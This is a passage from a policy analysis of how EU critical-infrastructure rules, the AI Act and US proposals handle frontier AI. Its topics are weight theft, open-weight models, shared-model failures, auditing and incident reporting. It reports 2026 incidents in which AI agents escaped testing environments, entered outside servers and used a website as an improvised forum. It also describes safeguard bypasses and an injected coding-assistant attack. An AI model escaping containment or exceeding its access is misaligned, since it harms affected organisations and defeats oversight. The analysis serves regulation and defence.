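A distilled model can fall below the compute threshold because its developer need not count the computation used to train the original model. But a developer that merges existing weights into a new model must count the computation used to produce them. The rules therefore cover models built from copied weights much more reliably than models trained to reproduce another model's abilities.

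Distillation can happen without the original developer's consent. Americans for Responsible Innovation describe attackers who repeatedly query a hosted model and train a new model on its replies. A White House memorandum of April 2026 described "industrial-scale campaigns" to do this to American frontier models. The Commission can designate the resulting model for its capabilities only after finding it.

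### Weights that nobody can recall

A security plan under the ECI Directive governed the risk as long as the operator controlled the asset. At Baumgarten, the operator could shut a valve, evacuate the site or replace a part. Similarly, the developer of a hosted AI model can block a user, strengthen a safeguard or switch the model off. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights, because anyone can copy the model again and run it on an unmonitored private system. Theft has much the same effect, although the thief may not share the copy.

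The best response is to prevent the theft. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights, according to the attackers each should be able to stop:

- level 1: amateurs
- level 2: professional hackers making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at once
- level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- level 4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies
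- level 5: those agencies' top-priority operations.

The higher levels are very demanding. Attackers can infer secrets from a data centre's noise or power use, and Americans for Responsible Innovation cite RAND's finding that the research needed for adequate defences remains underdeveloped.

The Code of Practice requires each signatory to state which attackers its measures are meant to stop, rather than assigning every company one of these levels. A company that planned for criminals and dishonest employees, but not for foreign governments, would be aiming for roughly level 3. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the Code also requires each company to prevent people from copying weights to devices the company does not manage. Companies must protect the weights in storage and in transit, limit entry to data centres to staff who need it, and regularly inspect the sites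 for unauthorised people and equipment.

These measures are the part of the Code closest to the permanent measures in Annex II. They also have to work better. A fence that stops 99 out of 100 intruders may be adequate at a gas hub, where guards can remove the last one, but an intruder who leaves an AI company with the weights has already done the lasting damage. The European Commission counts the theft of weights as a serious incident that the provider must report, even if the model itself did the copying, but reporting the theft can only help warn possible victims and can't recover the stolen copy.

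One company's plan also covers only part of the risk if several companies have similar models. Suppose five developers each face a 5% chance of theft a year. The chance that at least one has its weights stolen within three years is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. If four of them cut their annual risk to 1% and the fifth does nothing, the chance is still about 24%. This is a good argument for common minimum standards, which the ECI Directive lacked.

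The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since guarding it does little good when criminals can get a better one free. How soon companies can stop guarding older models therefore depends on how quickly open-weight models improve. The measures also end when a developer publishes its own weights.

#### Open-weight models with systemic risk

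The AI Act exempts developers of some free and open-source models from certain duties, such as keeping technical documentation for the authorities. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties under Article 55 whether the model is open or closed.

Publishing the weights makes several of those duties much harder to carry out. A developer can restrict or withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected. If the weights are public, the developer can remove its own download, but existing copies remain. The developer therefore has to make nearly all of its safety decisions before release, and those decisions have to hold up against fine-tuning and tools that do not yet exist. A sensible assessment would test versions without safeguards as well as the version the developer intends to publish.

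These duties may not apply to many leading open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10²⁴. All three are well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although the AI Act may count some computation that these estimates leave out. For the duties to apply to models below the threshold, the Commission would have to designate them individually.

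American policy has a similar gap. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly did not cover open models as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

#### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how long a developer's safeguards can keep an ability out of general circulation. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months in May.

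Such figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to the public tests. Raschka also notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

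The results for hacking are similar. AISI found that on short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, so the results do not show how often an attack on a real hospital would succeed. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the strongest open model at hacking.

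Restricting a model's release may only briefly delay the spread of similar capabilities, as GLM-5.3 shows. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a separate experiment supports their finding about the model's abilities. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

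If Barry's gap of six to seven months is measured from the model's release, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of early 2026 and was somewhat weaker than Mythos. The ECI Directive's one-year deadline for a security plan is still longer than any of these estimates. By the time an operator filed its first plan, people might be able to download a model with the same abilities from someone the plan did not bind.

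A delay of a few months can still be valuable. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Each flaw they fixed before August left one fewer for users of GLM-5.3 to exploit. Designation could help by requiring the developer to warn hospitals, banks and software companies as soon as its tests reveal a dangerous new ability. The plan would then cover preparing for that ability to spread, as well as the developer's own model.

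### The same flaw in every copy

The ECI Directive had governments examine assets individually. When the Baumgarten gas hub in Austria exploded, the effects spread through the pipelines, and countries with other sources of gas could limit the damage. The faulty seal did not cause seals to fail at other sites. Copies of an AI model all have the same weights, so a trick that defeats the safeguards of one copy will probably defeat those of the others. Harm can therefore appear in every member state at once, even if no physical infrastructure connects the places affected.

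Suppose every member state uses AI to sort urgent hospital referrals, and in each country the system has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. In the first column of the table, the countries use different models that fail independently. In the second, they all use the same model, and any flaw affects all of them.

| In one year | Independent failures | One common failure |
|---|---:|---:|
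| Average number of countries affected | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Chance that at least one country is affected | 24% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more are affected | 0.24% | 1% |
| Chance that all 27 are affected | 1 in 10⁵⁴ | 1% |

An official looking at one country would see the same 1% annual risk of failure whether countries shared a model or used separate ones. Sharing a model makes failures less frequent, because 99 years out of 100 pass without one. But when the shared model fails, every country loses its system at once, so none can lend its neighbours spare capacity.

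Real systems are somewhere in between. Hospitals give the same model different instructions and tools, and some add their own checks, so a shared flaw may do serious harm in one place and none in another. But even a small shared risk matters. If the 27 systems were independent except for a 0.1% chance of a shared failure, the chance of all of them failing together would be about 1 in 1,000.

Systems from several developers may still not be fully independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the main models come from a handful of companies and share much of their training data. It cites a warning from the US standards agency NIST about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many important decisions depend on the same model or algorithm. Two rival assistants might misread the same unusual symptom because they were trained on the same texts.

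Harmful changes can also spread through ordinary software updates. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon's coding assistant, a tool with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

A regime that designates one asset at a time is bad at finding weaknesses that many assets share, and the secrecy of the ECI lists made this harder. A register showing which model each essential service uses, similar to the one for financial companies under DORA, would let officials see how many hospitals depend on the same weights. Officials could then ask some of those hospitals to keep a second model from a different developer, or at least a procedure that works without AI. Developers could also release each update to 5% of customers first, which would limit the damage from a bad one.

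### What copying makes easier

Copying also removes some of the problems that made physical infrastructure hard to protect. If a fire destroys a data centre, the company can load the same weights onto servers elsewhere. At the speed assumed above, the example model would arrive in less than half an hour, far sooner than anyone could replace a large power transformer. The company still needs spare chips, power and network capacity at the second site, so its continuity plan should concentrate on those. Each backup is another file to guard, so companies have a reason to keep only as many as they need.

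A hosted service is also easier to repair than software on users' own machines. When the company finds a flaw in its safeguards, it can correct the model or add a filter, and every customer gets the new version with the next request. Firefox's more than 200 million users have to wait for updates. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 work backwards from security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to them. The problem is worse for the developer of an open-weight model, because people who want to misuse the model can keep the old copy.

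Testing may benefit the most from copying. Engineers can't destroy a gas hub to see how the network responds, and even a pressure test may interrupt supply. An AI developer can attack a duplicate thousands of times while the original continues to serve customers, which helps uncover rare failures. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, 1,000 tests have a 63% chance of revealing it, and 5,000 tests have a 99% chance. The developer can also give a government laboratory an identical copy to check its results. However, a duplicate in a laboratory has no real customers and may lack tools that the public version has.

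Open weights have advantages for continuity. AISI notes that organisations can run such models privately and that the developer cannot change or withdraw them. A hospital with its own copy could keep sorting referrals after the developer went bankrupt or lost its connection to Europe. But it would have to maintain the system itself, and it could miss security improvements that customers of a hosted service receive automatically.

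Supporters of open models also say they help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a hospital can't change tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both may be right, since a technology company has engineers who can deploy a new model immediately and most hospitals do not.

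### What stays fixed enough to designate

Since the weights move so easily, a designation needs to attach to something more stable. The main candidates are the company, the hosted service and the large data centre. The table shows how each would fare under open release, theft and the falling cost of reaching a given level of capability.

| Designate | If the developer publishes the weights | If someone steals the weights | If the same capability becomes cheaper |
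|---|---|---|---|
| The company | It can be made to test first, but then loses control | It must protect the weights and report the theft, but cannot control the thief | New developers may fall below the criteria |
| The hosted service | Copies run elsewhere are outside the designation | The thief does not need the service | The service still matters while customers depend on it |
| The large data centre | One copy needs few chips, but mass use needs many | The thief can use chips elsewhere | Smaller sites can do the same work |

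Duties that apply before release are best placed on the company, because it decides whether to publish the model and holds the test results. European infrastructure law has already moved from regulating assets to regulating entities, and Ball and Ramakrishnan favour the same approach for frontier AI. Officials can still hold a company responsible for a poor assessment of its model after the weights have spread, though penalties will not retrieve the weights.

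A greater difficulty for this approach is that developers need less and less compute to reach a given capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about a fifth of that and scored 20 points higher on Epoch's capability index, where about 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. A list based on the compute used to train today's frontier models could therefore miss a company that later reached the same capability with much less. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would add more companies each time, or accept that designation covers only the first developers to reach a dangerous capability. The second option seems more realistic, because those developers can give the earliest warning.

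The hosted service best fits the original purpose of the ECI Directive. Officials can measure how many hospitals use it, and the company that runs it can monitor, repair and restore it. A cheaper rival does not immediately make the service less important, because hospitals cannot switch quickly. If several companies host the same open-weight model, officials could designate the company whose service hospitals depend on most.

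Designating a hosted AI service as critical infrastructure does little to prevent misuse of models run elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier models within a year. An attacker can then run such a model at home, where no hosting company can refuse requests or keep records.

A data centre is the part of frontier AI that looks most like traditional infrastructure. It stands in one country, draws power from a particular substation and has a fence that guards can patrol. It might qualify as critical infrastructure because of its effect on the electricity grid. Americans for Responsible Innovation warn that the sudden loss of demand when a cluster of large data centres disconnects can destabilise a region's power system. In Europe, such a disturbance could cross a border and meet a test much like the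 one in the 2008 directive.

Large data centres are also harder to copy than models. Training a frontier model and serving millions of users both take so many chips that a thief with one set of weights could not quickly replace a major AI company. Limits on large-scale computing could slow a thief who wanted to run thousands of copies at once. But the thief could spread the work across smaller sites or rent capacity under another name, and the data centre's owner may not know what its customers are running.

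European governments could designate few of the most important AI data centres. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. All other countries, including the 27 EU members, share the remaining 18% or so. Ireland could require a data centre near Dublin to protect its power supply and control who enters the building, but it could not require this of one in Virginia, even if Irish hospitals depended on it.

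## Who checks the plan and who acts when it fails

Most large AI data centres are outside Europe, so European supervisors of frontier developers have to rely on documents, tests and control over access to the European market. The ECI Directive provided none of these at EU level. It required national authorities to check that each designated operator had a security plan and reviewed it regularly, but it did not require anyone to judge whether the plan would work.

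### What officials can see and order

| | ECI Directive | CER Directive | AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the plan | The operator, and its government if national law requires it | National authorities, through inspections and audits | The AI Office |
| Who judges it | Nobody at EU level, and national practice varied | National authorities, with advisory missions to a few entities | The AI Office, with outside experts if it wants them |
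| What officials can order | Nothing under the directive | Correction of failings | Risk reduction, restricted sales, withdrawal or recall |
| Largest penalty | None in the directive | Set by national law | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What the public learns | Total numbers of assets | Little about individual entities | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary |

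The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that a company can also be fined for ignoring a request, giving inaccurate information or refusing access to a model. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

Three per cent of a company's turnover exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, or about 11 days of sales. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, withdrawing its models there for two months would cost it about €670 million. Losing access to the market is therefore at least as serious a threat as the fine, but it would also cut off the hospitals and businesses that depend on those models.

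The AI Office prefers to begin with talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". It held them with developers throughout the year before it could impose fines. It intends to use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, including all the access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off any logging of what they do with the model. Otherwise, the developer could learn the questions they asked and train its next model to answer them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must look at their ownership, staff and funding, and at any contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

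In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act. In other cases, the company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a copy of the same regulation, the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct in question, by which time the company will probably have replaced the model.

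Reading a model report properly and repeating its most important tests takes skilled people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put the safety team at 40 people before the new powers took effect. If 5 to 15 companies have the extra duties, as the Code's drafting chairs assumed, that is roughly three to eight people per company. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in October of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

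### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left their testing environment and gained access to servers at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. In a separate case that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

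OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. It did not report two others, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026). In one, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent security researchers made this public in September. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious allegations. In the other, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

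It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report either of them. Article 55 requires a provider to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but leaves room for argument about how serious an incident must be. The Commission had published a standard reporting form in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*), but a standard form doesn't settle which incidents a company must report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's duty did cover the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office.

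The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it had demanded information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright from unnamed leading developers. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

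OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. It asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October, so they may have been a second round.

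On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc's account of that report, the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had requested information and were assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

Within four months of gaining its powers, the AI Office had demanded evidence from named companies about particular events. This was much faster than anything under the ECI Directive, whose evaluators were still asking governments for opinions ten years after it was adopted. But the AI Office depended on others to find those events. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the most serious ones themselves, and independent researchers exposed the RubyGems case. In October, members of the Scientific Panel told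 Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

### Whether the AI Act covers testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Euronews article *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of whether that exemption still applies when a model escapes.

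Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks that the EU AI Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service.

An unnamed Commission official said that the AI Office will not enforce the rules during the testing phase, but that the AI Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official thought the Hugging Face incident met this condition. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

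The official's reading depends on where the harm occurs, so identical failures could get different treatment. The table applies both readings to four hypothetical events and adds a rule tied to the testing site, like the rules for gas hubs and chemical plants.

| Event | Scannell's reading | Commission official's reading | Rule attached to a site in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company tests a model in a badly isolated environment, but nothing escapes | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
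| The model escapes and enters systems only outside the EU | Exempt | Probably exempt | Covered |
| The model escapes and affects customers in the EU | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| The company sells the model in the EU, and it then enters an outside system | Covered | Covered | Covered |

If none of the three organisations that Anthropic's model entered had operations or customers in the EU, the official's argument would not apply to that incident, however poor the containment was.

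The Commission may have narrower arguments. It treats all versions from one large training run as a single model, so it could argue that the duties applied to the version under test if OpenAI or Anthropic already had another version from the same run on sale in Europe. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument would apply the rules to more of a developer's internal work than the official's position would, and would be harder to reconcile with the exemption.

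This dispute would hardly arise under a law that applies to a physical site. If an explosion had occurred at Baumgarten while the operator was testing a new filtering unit, before using it to supply anyone, it would still have happened at the designated site, and the operator's plan would have had to deal with it. Seveso III goes further and requires a safety report before a new plant starts operating.

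The Commission likens the Hugging Face incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That comparison supports more regulation than its official claimed, because governments set safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses before any virus escapes. If the Commission can act only after an escape, it has no power over the isolation, monitoring and staffing that would have prevented it.

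*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that, on the day she met the Scientific Panel, Virkkunen described the existing rules as adequate for dealing with rogue agents. She may be right about agents that escape into Europe, but the official's own account leaves a gap for tests that are merely careless, and only a change in the law would clearly close it.

### Reaching companies outside Europe

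A rule that applies to sites in Europe would have covered neither incident if the tests ran on American servers. The AI Act at least gives the Commission a way to reach the companies, because it covers anyone who supplies the EU market and requires foreign providers to have a representative there.

How much the Commission can achieve with requests, fines and sales bans depends on how much business the developer does in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic have many customers in the EU, so they have strong reasons to answer requests. A developer with no European sales could leave a fine unpaid and would lose little from a sales ban. The Commission could still warn possible victims, but it could not make that developer improve its tests.

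A company could also respond to strict supervision by releasing its strongest models everywhere except Europe. Attackers elsewhere could then use those models against European hospitals and banks, which would not be able to use them for defence. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, so a company may cooperate without being ordered to, but it can then choose the terms.

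American authorities have more direct power over American companies. On 14 October, the day Euronews published its report, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. Cooperation between the two investigations would help, since the evidence is probably the same. But Uuk reports that the US government opposes international regulation of AI. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the proposal, and the EU has backed it.

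### Auditors and government testers

An American law could cover the testing that European law may leave out. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, published on 2 June 2026, would have outsiders check developers' work. So would the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a draft bill dated 22 July in the name of Representative Jay Obernolte. OpenAI wants the government's testers to come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already evaluates some models before release.

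| Check | Who does it | What they judge | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit (OpenAI) | An independent firm hired by the developer | Whether the developer follows safety requirements and its own framework | Yearly |
| Evaluation (OpenAI) | CAISI | A model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk | Before public release of the most capable models |
| Technical assessment (OpenAI) | An organisation certified by CAISI | Security, internal use, and how far AI is speeding up AI research | Periodically |
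| Audit (FRONTIER draft) | An independent firm hired by the developer | Whether the developer has substantially followed its own framework | Yearly |
| Verification (FRONTIER draft) | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | At least every six months |

A company can pass a compliance audit by setting itself easy rules and following them. The draft lists nine subjects for the framework, including risk thresholds and protection of unreleased weights, but not the containment of models during tests. An auditor could therefore approve a company's compliance without examining the kind of environment from which OpenAI's models escaped.

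The draft's licensed verifiers would have a wider job. They would judge whether the safeguards are adequate, including for models the company uses only internally. They would send each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not soften it first.

In the draft, however, "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion. A verifier would have to estimate both figures. The benefits go mostly to the company and its customers, while the damage could fall on anyone. Under the EU's Code, a company also decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it sets its risk tiers in advance and cannot justify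 a risk simply by the size of its market.

Few companies would need a verifier, because the requirement covers only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Yearly audits start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, and a company must meet both conditions. Anthropic's proposal to Congress, by contrast, would cover any company above the computing threshold that met either its revenue or its spending condition. The new company described earlier, with its cheaply trained frontier model, would not be audited under either set of rules.

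Critics of private auditing worry that a firm will be lenient with the client that pays it. The draft bars financial ties between developer and auditor and forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. The licensing rules for verifiers deal with this better. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it checked turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives it a strong reason to report faults, and perhaps to report so many minor ones that officials struggle to find the important ones.

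A government body could avoid the conflict of interest by doing the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this feasible because there are so few frontier developers. But capacity is a problem, and OpenAI wants CAISI to have permanent funding and classified computing facilities before it takes on compulsory evaluations. If CAISI then missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so an understaffed agency would check very little.

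Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could evaluate a model and recommend safeguards, but it could not block the release. The developer would only have to publish the findings and its response. The AI Office may see a model report only on release day, but it can order the developer to withdraw the model afterwards. OpenAI's plan would put the most pressure on developers through government purchasing, by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised evaluation.

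Audits can also disappear before anyone carries them out, as New York's did when lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act.

### Secrecy and publication

The ECI Directive kept even the identity of an asset secret. There was a reasonable case for doing this with a gas hub, because a weak junction is slow and expensive to rebuild and may stay weak for years.

AI companies can often fix a flaw in a hosted service within days, and a description of the flaw is much less dangerous after that. Secrecy can therefore be temporary, like the 90 days that researchers usually give a software maker to fix a flaw before they publish it. This argument fails for open-weight models, because people can keep using the old copy, and it is weaker when a rival's model has the same flaw.

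Whether to publish information also depends on what it is. In the scenario where a novice attacks a hospital, the company's assessment might include the trick that defeats the safeguards, the finding that the model doubles a novice's chance of success, and the reasons for releasing the model anyway. Officials need all three. Publishing the trick would help criminals. Publishing the finding might show them which model to try, but it would also warn hospitals and let outside researchers challenge the company's test. Publishing the reasons for release would help an attacker least, and it would reveal more about the company's judgement than publishing the trick or the finding.

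The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for publication. Euractiv reported on RubyGems, and OpenAI then came under pressure, because researchers outside the company and the government had published their findings. Under a secrecy rule like the one from 2008, the researchers might not have known whom to tell.

On the other hand, publicity may discourage companies from reporting. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, a legal nonprofit sued it under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, but other companies will have noticed it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has tried to reassure companies that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This addresses their fears about the AI Office, but it can't prevent lawsuits based on facts they have made public. A confidential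 report, followed by a public account without the sensitive details, would probably produce more information than secrecy or immediate publication.

European law already has a workable method for separating a company's secrets from information that can be published. In formal proceedings, the Commission can require a company to identify each passage it considers secret, justify the claim and briefly describe what it has removed. If the company doesn't do so, the Commission can assume that the document contains no secrets. It can also publish information over the company's objection if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving at least a week's notice. These rules cover only documents in a formal case, so they do not make ordinary model reports public.

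The FRONTIER Act draft applies a similar idea to routine publications. A developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe and justify each removal and send officials the full version. One permitted ground is protecting the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover most of a safety framework. The draft is also inconsistent about the yearly audit. Its general rule on redactions would give the Commerce Department a complete copy of the published report, but its section on audits gives officials access only to a redacted one. If the audit section prevailed, officials would learn little more from an audit than the public would.

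The draft would, however, end secrecy about who is on the list by having the Commerce Department publish the names of all large frontier developers that had registered. The leading AI companies are already well known, so naming them would reveal nothing, and outsiders could notice if one was missing.

### Reporting and responding to incidents

Reporting gives officials evidence, but people whose systems a model has entered need help sooner. The FRONTIER draft would create a federal incident regime and define incidents broadly, covering loss of control of a model, theft of its weights, catastrophic harm, and cases in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer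 would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Members of the public could also submit reports, so researchers like those who exposed the RubyGems case would have somewhere to send their evidence.

The report would have to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The Hugging Face breach would therefore probably have qualified as a loss of control, even though it happened in testing. OpenAI's blueprint, published the month before the company disclosed the breach, calls more narrowly for reports of incidents involving deployed models, so an escape by an unreleased model might not count. Its periodic technical assessments would cover internal use, but an assessment could come months after an incident.

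The draft's reporting rules allow fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. At that rate, fines on a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would take 600 days to reach the 3% of revenue that the AI Office could impose at once. Daily fines are better suited to late reports, though, because they grow until the company files.

Suppose a model under test in Virginia enters the computers of hospitals in Ireland, France and Poland. The developer has to notice and stop it. The cloud company may have to cut the connection if the developer is slow. Each hospital needs to know which systems to isolate and whether it can trust its records, and national cybersecurity agencies need to look for other victims. A 72-hour reporting deadline is too slow for any of this, as are the two to 15 days that the EU's Code allows for a first report. Both reports go to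 officials, and neither rule requires the developer to call the hospitals.

Mengesha argues that frontier AI policies concentrate on prevention but neglect this kind of coordinated response. Under Mengesha's proposed registry, everyone involved would already have filed a plan. For the hospitals, a plan might name the person at the cloud company who can cut the connection, set a time limit for warning victims, and specify which agency coordinates the three countries.

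The response to the summer's incidents supports her argument. The AI Office requested information, the FTC demanded documents and a nonprofit went to court. All three were trying to establish, weeks or months later, what had gone wrong and who was responsible. That work is necessary, but it would not have helped an organisation while a model was inside its network. Virkkunen's Scientific Panel did hold a special meeting on loss of control, but the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page dates it to 9 October, more than two months after OpenAI's disclosure.

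One useful element of the ECI Directive is the security liaison officer, who gave the authorities a contact at every designated asset. The FRONTIER draft would similarly require each large developer to register a first, second and third point of contact. The first would receive inquiries under the law, but the draft states no task for the other two. For emergencies, at least one of the three would need to be available at all hours, as Slovakia suggested for liaison officers in 2007, and have the authority to shut a model down without waiting for a meeting.

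A registry could go out of date as quickly as any other plan, and a detailed one would be useful to an attacker. The best check on such plans is to rehearse them. Seveso III's three-year interval for testing emergency plans would be far too long for AI models, which change much faster than chemical plants. But a developer can run a copy of its model against a simulated hospital network on any working day, with the cloud company and the national agencies taking part.
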